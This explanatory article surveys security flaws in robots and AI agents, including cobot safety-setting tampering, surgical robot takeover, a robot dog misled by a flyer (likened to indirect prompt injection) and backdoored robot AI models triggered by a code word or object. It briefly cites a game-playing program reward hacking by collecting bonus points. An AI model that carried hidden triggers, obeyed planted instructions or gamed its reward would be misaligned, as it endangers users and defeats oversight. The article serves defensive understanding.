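# Hacking of human-robot and human-agent systems, and the defences proposed

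## What does it mean to hack a machine that works with people?

Hacking a machine means making it do something, or hand over something, that its owner has not allowed. Robots and software agents run on ordinary computers, so most ways of breaking into a computer also work on them. But a factory arm moves within reach of a worker, and a software agent may have access to somebody's email and bank account. An outsider who takes control of the arm could injure the worker, and one who takes control of the agent could use any access it has.

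The word "hacking" covers events that deserve different weight. Researchers break into robots to find and publish flaws, people occasionally discover a flaw by accident, and criminals attack for gain or out of malice. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible under test conditions, not that anyone has tried it on a stranger. Researchers carried out all the robot takeovers in this section.

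### The machines and the people around them

A human-robot system consists of a robot, the people who work beside it, steer it or live with it, and the software and networks that connect them. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for physical collaboration between people and devices. The broader definition is better suited to security because the operator may be in another building and an attacker may get in through the operator's connection.

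Factories have traditionally kept robots behind fences, but a collaborative robot, or cobot, shares an unfenced workspace with people. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a spot-welding cell of this kind. An operator sits at the cell's open side and exchanges work pieces with the robot across a shared hand-over area, while the welding machine stands on the robot's far side. Staff can also walk into the cell while it is running. In such a workspace, the process or whatever the arm is holding is often more dangerous to people than the robot itself.

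Other robots work far from the person in charge of them. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, which an operator steers through an app and watches through its cameras. People use simpler robots at home, such as Shark's connected vacuums, which store a map of the rooms they clean. Humanoid robots are also on sale, including the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree. The people near a home robot often include children, guests and others who never chose its settings and could not change them.

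An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts for a person by using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. Unlike a robot, it has no body. Someone might ask an agent to go through an inbox, find the unpaid invoices and pay them. The agent then opens the messages, reads the attachments and fills in the bank's forms, using access that its user has given it. The agent and the people who instruct, supervise or rely on it make up a human-agent system.

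### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, so the flaw need not be in the code. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* page defines an exploit as something, such as software, that "misuses a vulnerability to attack a system". A robot can therefore have a vulnerability for years before anybody writes an exploit for it.

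Authentication means checking who is asking. People prove who they are with something they know (a password), something they have (a card) or something they are (a fingerprint). Gleirscher and colleagues point out that most systems check only at the start of a session, so a worker who walks away from a cobot's terminal leaves it open to whoever comes next. Authorisation means checking that this party may do what it is asking to do. It typically follows authentication, according to Washington University in St. Louis's definition in *Authorization*. Designers sometimes include authentication but forget authorisation.

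Two recent cases in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) illustrate the gap. A Unitree cloud service would release a robot's secret key to anyone logged in to a Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. Each Shark vacuum identified itself to the company's cloud system with a digital certificate, whose permissions were so broad that one vacuum's certificate could be used to command other people's vacuums. Both companies corrected these errors in July 2026.

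Remote code execution means running your own program on someone else's machine over a network or radio link. It is more serious than most flaws because the attacker is not limited to the commands the manufacturer provided. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports two such flaws in a version of the G1. Each gives access to "root", the account with full control of a computer. On this robot, that computer runs the movement, cameras and speakers.

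Public vulnerabilities usually receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. According to Epoch AI, each number is assigned by a numbering authority, typically the product's vendor or an outside security research organisation. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports 48,171 new entries for 2025 and cites a forecast of 70,135 for 2026. An entry mainly helps people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a post on a robotics forum, quotes the catalogue's own description, which says an entry contains a number, a brief description and references, but no information on risk, impact or fixes. Many entries now come with a severity score, though. A robot with no CVE numbers may still have many flaws that nobody has looked for or reported.

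### Where the attacker stands

The usual severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), depends partly on where the attacker has to be. In version 3.1, as the Eclipse Foundation explains, the options are physical access to the device, an account on it, a place on the same local network or within Bluetooth range, and access from anywhere. The score is higher when the attacker can be farther away. According to the version 4.0 specification, quoted in Docs.rs' programming documentation *cvss 2.2.0*, this is because more people can reach a flaw across a network than can touch a device.

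Judging risk by the number of possible attackers is sensible for a web server, but it may mislead for robots because it leaves out what each attacker could do. For example, somebody within Bluetooth range of a humanoid robot can often see who is standing next to it.

Attackers across the internet usually get in through the robot's cloud service or through a home network that accepts outside connections. Attackers within radio range could include a stranger in a parked car or a neighbour with months to work on the household Wi-Fi password. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme took full control of a Unitree G1 robot from Bluetooth range, without pairing or a password. Laflamme calls the attack "wormable", meaning that one hacked G1 could pass it to the next, but tested this only on two robots in one room. Unitree has since released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme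 has not checked it.

Few of the reported flaws in robots, drones and their AI software require an attacker to touch the hardware. On December 2, 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of these flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required physical contact. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 were open to an attacker on a network who had no login and needed no action from the user. These figures describe reported flaws, not attacks, and they depend on what researchers chose to examine.

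The small number for physical access is also misleading, because anyone can get physical access to a product by buying one. If all units share a secret, or trust one another too much, an attacker can use one device to reach the rest. The researcher who studied the Shark vacuums extracted the certificate from a machine bought for the purpose, then used it to command a second one through the cloud.

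A supply-chain attacker alters a component, a software update or an AI model before the machine reaches its owner. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes computer scientists who planted a hidden behaviour in a robot's AI model that a single secret code word set off. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) reports on work at Binghamton University on the same kind of danger, an AI model that serves as a Trojan horse against the robot's users. The owner of such a robot could be exposed even with a strong password and a well-protected network.

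In the last position, the attacker needs no connection to the machine and only places text or an object where the machine will perceive it. At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, researchers from the company VicOne showed a robot dog that ran on a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They had trained it to take a fighting stance at a picture of a boxer and to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman. When they laid a conference flyer with large, bold words about combat over the woman's picture, the dog switched to punching, as described in iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. This was a staged demonstration with a model that VicOne itself had trained, so it doesn't show how often a commercial robot would react this way. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the flyer is a web page or an email,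 and planting instructions there is called indirect prompt injection.

### Why a safe machine can still be insecure

Robot makers have decades of experience in preventing accidents, but a robot with a good safety record may still be vulnerable to hackers. In their talk *The Future of Household Robots* (2009), Tamara Denning and colleagues at the University of Washington define a secure system as one that behaves as intended even in the presence of an adversary, and a safe system as one that does so even in the presence of accidental failures.

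The two fields also calculate differently. In the account of Gleirscher and colleagues, safety engineers traditionally take

safety risk = likelihood × severity,

where the likelihood is that of a hazard and the severity is that of the injury it might cause. Security engineers start from the threat and the access it has, and multiply these by a broader set of losses, which includes the business, its secrets and its reputation. The word "likelihood" is where the trouble lies. An engineer can estimate how often a sensor fails from tests and from past use. No such record exists for a decision by an attacker, who may do nothing for years and then strike every robot of one model on the same day.

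Suppose two sensors watch the hand-over area of the welding cell, and each misses a person once in 10,000 entries (the numbers are invented). If their failures are independent, both miss the same person with probability 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or once in 100 million entries. Most people would accept that risk. But the failures are not independent if an attacker controls the program that reads both sensors. The attacker can make both miss a person at the same time, and can wait until somebody is in the cell to do it. The two sensors still protect against faults caused by dust and worn cables, and the calculation is still correct for those faults.

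Timing matters for the same reason. Gleirscher and colleagues call the cause of an accident "latent" while there is still time, and a working safety measure, to prevent it. This happens many times a day when a robot arm and an operator both head for the hand-over area, and the robot stops or limits its force. If someone has disabled the stop, the same movement leads to a collision.

Fences, light components and soft surfaces still help protect people when a robot is hacked, because an attacker cannot change them through software. Measures that depend on sensors and a controller, such as slowing down when a person comes near, are only as trustworthy as that controller. Designers of cobots have been replacing fences with measures that rely on a controller so that people and robots can work together, which has made people's safety depend more on security.

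Safety and security sometimes conflict. For safety, anyone near a robot should be able to stop it at once without a password, but the same open access over a network is a security weakness. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, reports in an advisory that a missing login check on the Vision 60 robot exposes its emergency stop, steering and cameras to outsiders on the robot's own Wi-Fi. The advisory lists no fix.

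### What can go wrong, from 2009 to the present

Most of the harms that worry researchers today appear in *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009). The team bought three robots and examined what an outsider could do with them. The Rovio was a webcam on wheels for adults, the Spykee was a children's "spy" toy with a camera, and the RoboSapien V2 was a walking toy that could grip things.

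The Rovio came without a password. Even after the owner set one, anyone who could reach the robot over the network could watch its video without entering the password. The Spykee encrypted its connection to a distant user but did not verify who was at the other end, so an attacker in the middle could pose as each side to the other and collect the login details. An attacker with the login details for either robot could drive it. The RoboSapien had no network connection, only an infrared remote control, and the researchers found no meaningful attack that used this robot alone.

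Researchers found one attack that used two robots. In their laboratory, they used an infrared repeater to make a RoboSapien pick up a set of keys and hold them in front of a hacked Rovio. The Rovio's camera took a picture clear enough to copy the keys from, though the researchers did not make a copy. The experiment is somewhat contrived, but it revealed a problem that no single manufacturer can solve, since each robot supplied an ability that the other lacked.

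From these tests they worked out what a hacked robot could do to a household:

- It could injure someone, for instance by tripping an old person with poor balance. A care robot could also do harm by not acting, if it failed to dispense a medicine.
- Spying was the most immediate danger, because both camera robots could move around, and the Spykee was likely to be in a child's bedroom.
- Sabotage ranged from pushing a fragile object down the stairs to driving the robot itself down them. (In a factory, the corresponding damage is a batch of defective products.)
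- The copied keys would be a means of theft, as would opening a door or window for a burglar.
- An attacker could misuse trust. Children become attached to robots, and a parent might use the Spykee to talk to a child from afar, so a stranger's voice through the same speaker could do real distress. Sounds from a robot could also confuse a person with dementia.

The researchers caused none of these harms, and in their talk they described many of the risks at the time as minor. They also said there had been "no attacks on robot security yet". They based their forecast on the history of computers, where attacks came later than the technology and then multiplied.

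The number of known flaws has grown. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) lists 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots, found with the help of an AI tool, and rates 16 of them critical. Its compilers assigned the severity scores themselves, some entries come from reading code without a working attack, and a few concern breaches of regulations. The Robotic Hacking Community judges that 81 of the 255 robot-specific flaws in its database could seriously affect physical safety.

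Securing a home network protects household robots less than it did in 2009. That year, Denning and colleagues noted that most of the flaws they had found would not matter on a well-secured home network, though they doubted that people would secure theirs. One of the three robots in *Cybersecurity AI*, a lawnmower, has its own mobile-data connection, which bypasses the home network and which its owner cannot switch off. The flaw in the Shark vacuums was in the company's cloud, so owners could not fix it by changing any setting at home. SharkNinja repaired it there without owners having to install anything.

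## Where can an attacker get in?

A robot's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send data to it or take data from it. These include a service port under the casing, the Wi-Fi antenna, the maker's servers, and the camera and microphone, which take in whatever is in front of them. Most known attacks on robots exploit a component that acts on an input without checking it, which security engineers call trusting the input.

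Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) surveyed humanoid security in *SoK*, drawing 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences from 89 studies. Their examples cover nearly every way an attacker can get in, but most involve other machines, such as factory arms, drones and self-driving cars. Only about six of the 39 kinds of attack are based on tests with a humanoid.

### One command, from phone to motor

Suppose someone taps a button in a phone app to send a humanoid robot to the kitchen. Designs differ, but the command typically travels like this:

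1. The app sends the command over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, or through the maker's cloud service, which checks the user's account.
2. A program on the robot turns the command into a task.
3. Planning software, which may include an AI model, chooses a route from a map and the latest sensor readings.
4. The middleware carries the plan, as a stream of short messages, to the programs that control the legs.
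5. Those programs work out how each joint should move, typically once every 1 to 10 milliseconds.
6. Small controllers at the motors, which run their own built-in software (firmware), set the current.
7. Sensors measure how the body moved and send the readings back to steps 3 and 5.

At step 6, the motor controller receives only a number, with no record of whether the owner, a faulty program or an intruder produced it. An attacker who can insert messages at step 4 therefore doesn't need the owner's phone or password. Someone who has stolen the owner's account can control the robot without knowing anything about motors, because the robot's software turns each button tap into motor commands.

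An attack on a robot's low-level components can also affect the software that depends on them. In an example from Surve and colleagues, an attacker overwrites firmware through a hardware port. The altered firmware distorts the robot's estimate of its own position, and then its planner's decisions, without any further break-in.

An attacker can sometimes disrupt a robot just by delaying its software. In an experiment cited by the survey, Li and colleagues made programs on a small research humanoid compete for the processor. The delays lasted only microseconds, but the robot missed deadlines in a balance routine that runs 1,000 times a second, and it fell over. This sensitivity to delay also limits the possible defences. An office network can tolerate a security check that takes a few seconds, but a walking robot may fall in that time.

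### Ports, firmware and updates

Ports for repair and testing often give access to anyone who can plug in a device. That was reasonable when robots stood in locked factories, but humanoids are meant for hospitals and public places, where a visitor can reach the casing. If an attacker rewrites the firmware, which runs below the operating system, security software running on top of the operating system may not detect the change.

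The usual protection is a digital signature, a code that only the maker can produce and that the robot checks before running software. Quarta and colleagues found that the handheld control unit of an industrial robot did not check for one. They installed altered firmware that survived a restart and showed the operator false information about what the robot was doing.

Signed updates still depend on the maker's security. Someone who steals the signing key, or alters the code before the maker signs it, can send out a harmful update that passes every check on every robot. Refusing updates would also block repairs. Signatures don't protect a robot's physical parts either. Belikovetsky and colleagues altered the design of a 3D-printed drone propeller so that it looked sound but broke in flight, causing a crash.

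### Radio links, the app and the cloud

Robots tend to trust nearby devices over short-range radio because a new robot is not yet on the household's Wi-Fi and has to get the network's name and password from a phone it has never connected to before. The weakness arises when a robot accepts such messages from anyone. Laflamme's takeover of the Unitree G1 began with setup messages of this kind, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

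The common mistake on Wi-Fi is to let any device on the network command the robot, as with the flaws described in INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*. Robots can also leak data over Wi-Fi. Giaretta and colleagues found that Pepper, a social robot from SoftBank, sent its video and sound unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could intercept both.

The maker's cloud service grants access based on the user's account or the robot's certificate, and in the Unitree and Shark cases it granted too much. Mistakes here can affect the most robots, because the same servers communicate with every connected robot of that type.

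Phone apps are a less obvious way in. The phone belongs to the user, so the robot's maker cannot be sure that nobody has changed what the app stores on it. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) showed that Unitree's Go2 robot dog trusted programs stored in its app. In an earlier version of the robot's software, the same component trusted programs sent as middleware messages. The two G1 flaws reported by The Hacker News also give attackers separate routes to full control, and only one starts over Bluetooth. Blocking one route may therefore leave the robot just as exposed.

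### Messages inside the robot

Programs inside a robot exchange messages under agreed names, such as one for joint angles. Many robots use the middleware ROS 2 for this, usually on top of the DDS messaging standard. Surve and colleagues observe that the default settings often favour ease of use over security. If the middleware does not check who sent a message, an intruder's program can pose as the camera or the planner.

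A subtler attack is to record a genuine message and send it again later. An old reading that the path is clear would pass a check of its sender, because it did come from the right sensor. The robot needs a way to tell that the message is out of date. Lauser and colleagues found that the DDS standard has a weakness to such replays even with its security features switched on.

### Sensors and the AI model

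Encryption does little to stop attacks that use false light or sound, because they deceive the sensor before it produces any data to encrypt. Lidar measures distance by timing reflections of laser light, and an attacker can shine their own pulses at it. In 92.7% of attempts, Cao and colleagues removed about 90% of the points that represented an obstacle, which could hide a pedestrian from a self-driving car. Other researchers have used sound to disturb the gyroscopes that keep drones level.

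Shi and colleagues made a four-legged robot called ANYmal fall in 87% of trials by adding small, carefully timed errors to its motion readings. The attack works only if the attacker can already alter those readings, which may be the hard part.

Sensors and moving parts also leak information. Shah and colleagues reconstructed what a robot was doing from smartphone recordings of its gear noise. In another experiment, researchers used a robot vacuum's lidar to eavesdrop on speech by measuring tiny vibrations in nearby objects.

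An attacker can get in through the scene in front of the AI model, its training data, or whoever supplied the finished model. Wang and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour in a model that controlled a robot arm. The arm worked normally until an ordinary-looking object came into view, so routine testing would probably have missed the hidden behaviour. Attacks through the scene are less dependable. One set of stickers fooled an object detector in 85.9% of video frames in the laboratory, but in only 40.2% outdoors.

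### The person at the interface

Robots that respond to speech usually accept commands from any voice they can make out. Zhang and colleagues activated voice assistants with ultrasound, which people cannot hear, and Sugawara and colleagues did it with a laser through a closed window. Someone standing beside a robot with the same weakness would not know that it had received a command. Face checks are also unreliable. Wu and colleagues fooled commercial 3D face recognition in 79.4% of attempts with light patterns made from ordinary photographs, though only when the system relied on depth alone.

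An attacker can also exploit people's trust in robots. Aroyo and colleagues had the humanoid robot iCub ask people for sensitive information and encourage them to gamble their winnings, and participants complied. Nobody had hacked the robot, but an attacker who controlled one could make the same requests. Surve and colleagues call this the least developed area of the field, with few papers and few tested defences.

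### Two ways to map the attack surface

Surve and colleagues sort all of this into seven layers, loosely modelled on a standard way of describing computer networks. Every attack and defence belongs to one layer:

| Layer | What it does | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Motors, power and body | 5 | 5 |
| Sensing and perception | Turns light, sound and movement into data | 5 | 5 |
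| Data processing | Runs the fast control loops | 4 | 4 |
| Middleware | Carries messages between programs | 4 | 4 |
| Decision-making | Plans and reasons | 11 | 7 |
| Application | Runs tasks, remote commands and updates | 5 | 5 |
| Social interface | Handles speech, gestures and faces | 5 | 5 |

The decision-making layer has the most attacks, partly because of how the survey divides them. Wang's robot arm supports two of the 11 entries. Another entry involves no attacker, only a program in a boat-racing game that kept collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. The number of layers is also a matter of convenience. The head of the security company VicOne divides much the same subject into five layers, according to iThome.

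The layers are useful mainly for showing how a problem spreads. Few of the surveyed studies looked at attacks that cross between layers. When the team estimated the risk of two-step attack paths on three humanoids, the riskiest mostly ran from sensing to data processing or from data processing to decision-making, the steps at which false readings turn into bad decisions.

*Security framework for industrial collaborative robotic cyber-physical systems* (Khalid, Kirisci and colleagues, 2018) classifies attacks on cobots by how much control they involve and how they affect the system's performance, and traces the effects on worker safety. It also groups attacks under availability, authentication and confidentiality. On a cobot, examples might be a stop signal that arrives too late, a movement command from an impostor, and a stolen recording of the production line.

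This approach suits a factory manager, who needs to know which attacks could injure someone. An engineer looking for the flaw would find the seven layers more useful, because a late stop signal could come from a jammed radio link, flooded middleware or altered firmware. Khalid and colleagues propose stronger data protection where subsystems connect, plus a module that monitors the system and reconfigures it when something goes wrong. They demonstrated this on a remote-control benchmark called NeCS-Car, which provides little evidence of how it would work beside a person.

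### Scoring three humanoids

Surve and colleagues also turned their lists into a score. They set the 39 attacks against the 35 defences in a table and rated how well each defence stops each attack, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (blocks it completely). For each robot, they then rated how fully the maker had put each defence in place, again from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two ratings gives the effective protection, e, of one defence against one attack. All the defences together give

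coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − e₃₅).

The robot's score is the average coverage, as a percentage, over all the attacks that apply to it. Attacks that are more likely or more harmful count for more.

Digit, a humanoid for warehouse work, scored 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9% and Pepper 39.9%. The team worked from public datasheets, official documents and a standard deployment scenario, and did not attack the robots. They also recalculated the scores 1,000 times while varying the inputs by up to 25%, which gave margins of about 3 to 4 percentage points. Small errors in the ratings therefore hardly affect the scores, but the recalculation cannot show whether a defence listed on a datasheet works.

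The formula's bigger problem is that it treats the defences as independent. If ten defences each offer only limited protection (0.25) and the maker has barely put them in place (also 0.25), each has an effective protection of 0.0625, but the formula gives the ten together 1 − 0.9375¹⁰, or about 48%. If a single stolen password gets past all ten, the true figure is zero. As with the two sensors that watch the welding cell, multiplying probabilities works for unrelated faults but not for an attacker who looks for what the defences have in common.

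So the G1's 48.9% doesn't mean that about half of all attacks on it would fail. A year later, Laflamme took full control of that model over Bluetooth. The rating for an individual layer measures how much its defences help against all attacks, so a layer can rate well and still have a vulnerability. The G1's application layer counts as a relative strength, yet the robot's listed weaknesses include unauthorised access to its command interface, which belongs to that layer.

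Surve and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank robots with very different abilities, since a simpler robot may score well just because it lacks the parts that attackers target. The scores are more useful to a manufacturer deciding what to fix first.

### Counting known flaws

The first analysis of the Robotic Hacking Community's database, which uses data up to November 16, 2026, found that attackers could use 79.1% of the flaws over a network or from nearby. This is its most quoted figure, but it covers drones and AI software as well as robots. Only 255 of the 1,134 records are specific to robots.

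*Modern Robotics & A.I.* reports that 127 of the 255 robot flaws (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the real gap could be smaller. Repairs to robots were already slow in 2021, when *Robot Cybersecurity, a review*, which draws on three years of security tests, put the average wait for a fix at several years.

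The group stresses that its figure of 81 robot flaws with possible serious physical effects is its own judgement, not a count of proven attacks. VicOne helped to build the database and sells security monitoring for robots, according to its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions*. It therefore benefits if the danger looks large, though that doesn't make the judgement wrong.

Very few of the reported flaws require physical contact, yet Surve and colleagues found the physical layer weak on all three humanoids. The two results measure different things. Researchers may not bother to report that they can open a robot with a screwdriver, while a flaw that can be exploited from a distance earns attention and sometimes a reward.

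Access also affects which robots researchers examine. Laflamme and a fellow researcher bought their Go2 with their own money. Few people could afford a surgical robot, so a short list of known flaws in one may only mean that few outsiders have examined it.

Looking for flaws is also becoming easier. The AI tool in *Cybersecurity AI* received only each robot's name and access to it, with no documentation or earlier research, according to IOActive (2026), a security company that contributed to the study. The company argues that a lack of specialist knowledge no longer holds attackers back. If so, the number of known flaws could rise quickly even if robots do not become less secure.

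None of these counts measures how often attacks happen. *Robot Cybersecurity, a review* reports a 2019 survey of 52 ROS users in which 51% had identified security weaknesses but only 9% had witnessed a cyberattack. The sample was small, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

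## How could a hacked factory, surgical or hospital robot hurt someone?

Researchers have worked out some of the steps by which a break-in could lead to an injury, using a factory arm, cobots and a surgical robot. A hacked robot might move when the people around it think it is switched off, or hit harder than its safety settings should allow. In surgery, a robot could harm the patient just by stopping at the wrong moment. None of the experiments hurt anyone, and most ended before causing a dangerous movement.

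### A factory arm that looks switched off

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of a factory robot's security. The team attacked an ABB IRB 140, a six-jointed arm that can carry 6 kg and has to work inside a cage. They assumed an attacker who could reach the factory's network but had no valid login, and combined several flaws to take full control of the arm's controller, the cabinet of computers that turns a program into movement.

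The researchers first reduced the arm's accuracy. The controller constantly compares where each joint is with where it should be, and corrects the difference. They halved the strength of that correction for one joint, then programmed the arm to move in a straight line. It strayed from the line by less than 2 mm, which an operator would probably not see. An error that small can still ruin a machined part. If the arm were welding a car body, a slightly misplaced weld could weaken the body, and the car's driver might later be hurt.

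The team made the handheld control unit show that the arm was in manual mode with its motors off, when it was in automatic mode with its motors on. If an operator believed the display, they might step close to the arm, and the attacker could then start a program. The researchers demonstrated the false display, but they did not demonstrate the arm moving towards a person.

An arm like this has some protections that a false screen cannot change. Its emergency stop is wired to a safety board made mostly of relays and fixed circuits, which users cannot reprogram. But somebody has to press the button, and Quarta and colleagues point out that a confused operator may react too slowly to a sudden movement. Some cobots rely more on software. The IRB 140 has a physical key switch to change between manual and automatic mode, while ABB's YuMi, a two-armed cobot that works without a cage, changes mode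 in software. The team had no YuMi to test, but they found signs in its code that an attacker could switch the mode without the operator.

They also prepared false settings that would have driven the IRB 140's joints past their physical limits. They did not run these on the arm, which had cost about $75,000 with its cage and installation. The technician who normally operated the arm reviewed the settings and confirmed that the effects would be destructive. The evidence for this attack is therefore the technician's opinion, backed by the team's own reading of the control software.

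ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws and published an advisory before the paper came out. Factories may be slow to install such patches, because an update can mean stopping production and may introduce new faults. The team also sent a survey to 50 robot specialists, and 20 replied. About 30% had robots accessible from the internet, 60% had customised the standard safety measures, and more than half did not consider a cyberattack realistic. Twenty people are too few to represent an industry, though other users may well know less than these specialists.

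### A cobot's safety settings

On cobots from the Danish company Universal Robots, the firm that installs the arm sets its maximum force, speed and momentum, along with virtual walls it may not cross, and locks these settings with a password.

IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots*, also from 2017, describes how an attacker on the network could change those settings. The attacker could combine six flaws to alter the limits, remove the virtual walls, disable the emergency buttons and then move the arm at will. IOActive developed the attack on the maker's simulator, running the control program from a real robot, and published a video of an arm swinging wildly. As evidence that such an arm could injure someone, IOActive cites a study at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, which found that even the fairly small UR5 could fracture a skull at low speed.

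IOActive had told the makers about its findings that January. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*, Rethink Robotics, which made two other cobots in the study, fixed the flaws in its robots in February. Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* reports that Universal Robots released an update in May that left the flaws in place. A Universal Robots manager said the company was "aware" of the findings and focused on improving its products.

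The 2018 US government advisory *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, from CISA, covers a flaw that IOActive's researchers first disclosed. The robot arms would run a program from anyone who could reach them over the network, and the flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The advisory lists no software fix. Universal Robots recommended keeping the arms off the internet, restricting access to their network, and letting only trusted people touch the controls.

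### Why a false speed reading is dangerous

One way to let people and robots share a space is to stop the arm whenever someone comes too close. ISO/TS 15066, an international technical specification for cobots, gives a formula for how close is too close. It calls the result the protective separation distance:

distance = person's travel + robot's travel before braking + robot's braking distance + allowances.

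The person's travel is the distance they move between when the system detects them and when the arm stops. The allowances cover errors in measuring positions and how far a hand can reach in before the sensors detect it.

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed that the specification assumes if nothing measures it. The arm is moving towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The monitoring system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to brake. The allowances come to 0.2 m. (Apart from the walking speed, the numbers are invented.)

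Suppose an attacker makes the arm move at 2.0 m/s while the monitor still receives a reading of 1.0 m/s. With the same brakes, the arm takes twice as long to stop and travels four times as far while braking.

| | At the reported speed (1.0 m/s) | At the true speed (2.0 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.6) = 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.20 m |
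| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | 1.09 m | 2.12 m |

The monitor triggers a stop when the person is 1.09 m away, but a safe stop requires 2.12 m. If the person keeps walking towards the arm and it slows down evenly, they collide about a third of a second later, with the arm still moving at roughly 1.2 m/s. A person standing still at 1.09 m would be unharmed, because the arm travels only 0.8 m before it stops.

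The monitor's arithmetic is correct in both cases, so checking the formula would not reveal the attack. A separate safety controller that measures the speed independently would make the attack much harder. But an attacker who can edit the safety settings, as in IOActive's demonstration, may not need to falsify any reading.

### Unexpected movements within the limits

Universal Robots argues that people need not worry today about hackers making its cobots hit workers. Martin Olesen, its head of software product management, told Dodds (2026, *Cobots vs. Hackers*) that independent safety functions limit speed and force even if an attacker controls the main controller. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming* partly supports this, concluding that an attacker would struggle to cause damaging movements if the safety system is correctly configured, but could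 still cause small unintended ones and interrupt production. Where the safety system was not correctly configured, the tool at the end of a robot's arm fell off.

Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026), published in March, warns that two faults in the company's control software can cause "serious injury or death". The screen could show a network connection as closed when it was open, and the arm could accept remote commands while a person beside it was moving it with the handheld control unit. Universal Robots found the problem in its own tests, had no reports from customers, and considers an accident unlikely, partly because an owner must first have opened a connection that is closed by default. A software update fixes both faults.

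Olesen's statement and the notice can both be true, because a limit on force makes a collision less severe but does not stop an arm from moving when someone's fingers are in the way. IOActive lists hazards that Universal Robots asks installers to consider, including sharp tools that pierce the skin and heavy loads that break bones. Like ABB's false screen, the March faults would also leave an operator standing next to an arm, believing that nobody else could move it.

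In May, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) disclosed a more serious flaw in the same software. If the arm's owner had turned on a particular network service, anyone who could reach it could run their own commands on the arm's controller without logging in. Like the 2018 flaw, it scored 9.8. This time the company had a fix, in the same update as the March repairs, and there were no known attacks when it published the advisory.

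Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*) that factory networks often have no internal barriers, so gaining initial access may not be difficult. In the least severe case, she said, an attacker would control one cobot, which might endanger people, but an attack could also spread to a whole fleet.

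Universal Robots now handles such reports better than it did in 2017. It publishes advisories with fixes, and its parent company has been authorized to assign CVE numbers since June 2025. For older arms, Olesen's advice to Dodds is close to what the company recommended in 2018: a separate network, a firewall and restricted physical access. This advice will stay relevant because an arm can remain in a factory for many years.

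### Surgery over a network

The Raven II is a two-armed surgical robot that universities use for research. The surgeon controls it over a network connection from a console, possibly far away. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) tested what an attacker on that connection could do. Twenty engineering students took the surgeon's place and used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of a standard surgical training exercise.

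Some attacks only disturbed the connection. When the robot lost more than half of its commands, it still worked, but gripping the blocks became difficult. The researchers also delayed messages in both directions by less than a second. The paper lists times for three students, who needed 33 to 65 seconds without delays and 72 to 745 seconds with them. In a real operation, the extra time could harm the patient.

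Other attacks changed the commands on their way to the robot, for example by making its arms move the wrong way. All five students with detailed results finished the task, and one did not seem to notice the attack. They adapted within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even when the researchers completely inverted the arms' movements, but that is a long time for an instrument inside a patient. Random combinations of these changes made students drop blocks or move the arms out of the permitted area.

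The researchers then took over the robot completely. It did not check who had sent a command, and it skipped any that seemed out of date. Once they sent commands that appeared newer than the student's, the robot followed theirs and ignored the student's.

Attackers could also misuse a robot's safety functions. The Raven II stops automatically if a command would make it move too fast or into a forbidden area, which protects the patient and anyone standing nearby. A single such command from the attacker stopped the robot, and repeating it kept anyone from restarting it. Removing the automatic stop wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot needs it to guard against ordinary mistakes.

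Bonaci and colleagues also describe a subtler attack that alters the video or touch feedback the robot sends to the surgeon. The surgeon would respond correctly to false information and injure the patient. A court might then have to decide whether the surgeon should have noticed. In their experiments, they delayed this feedback but did not falsify it.

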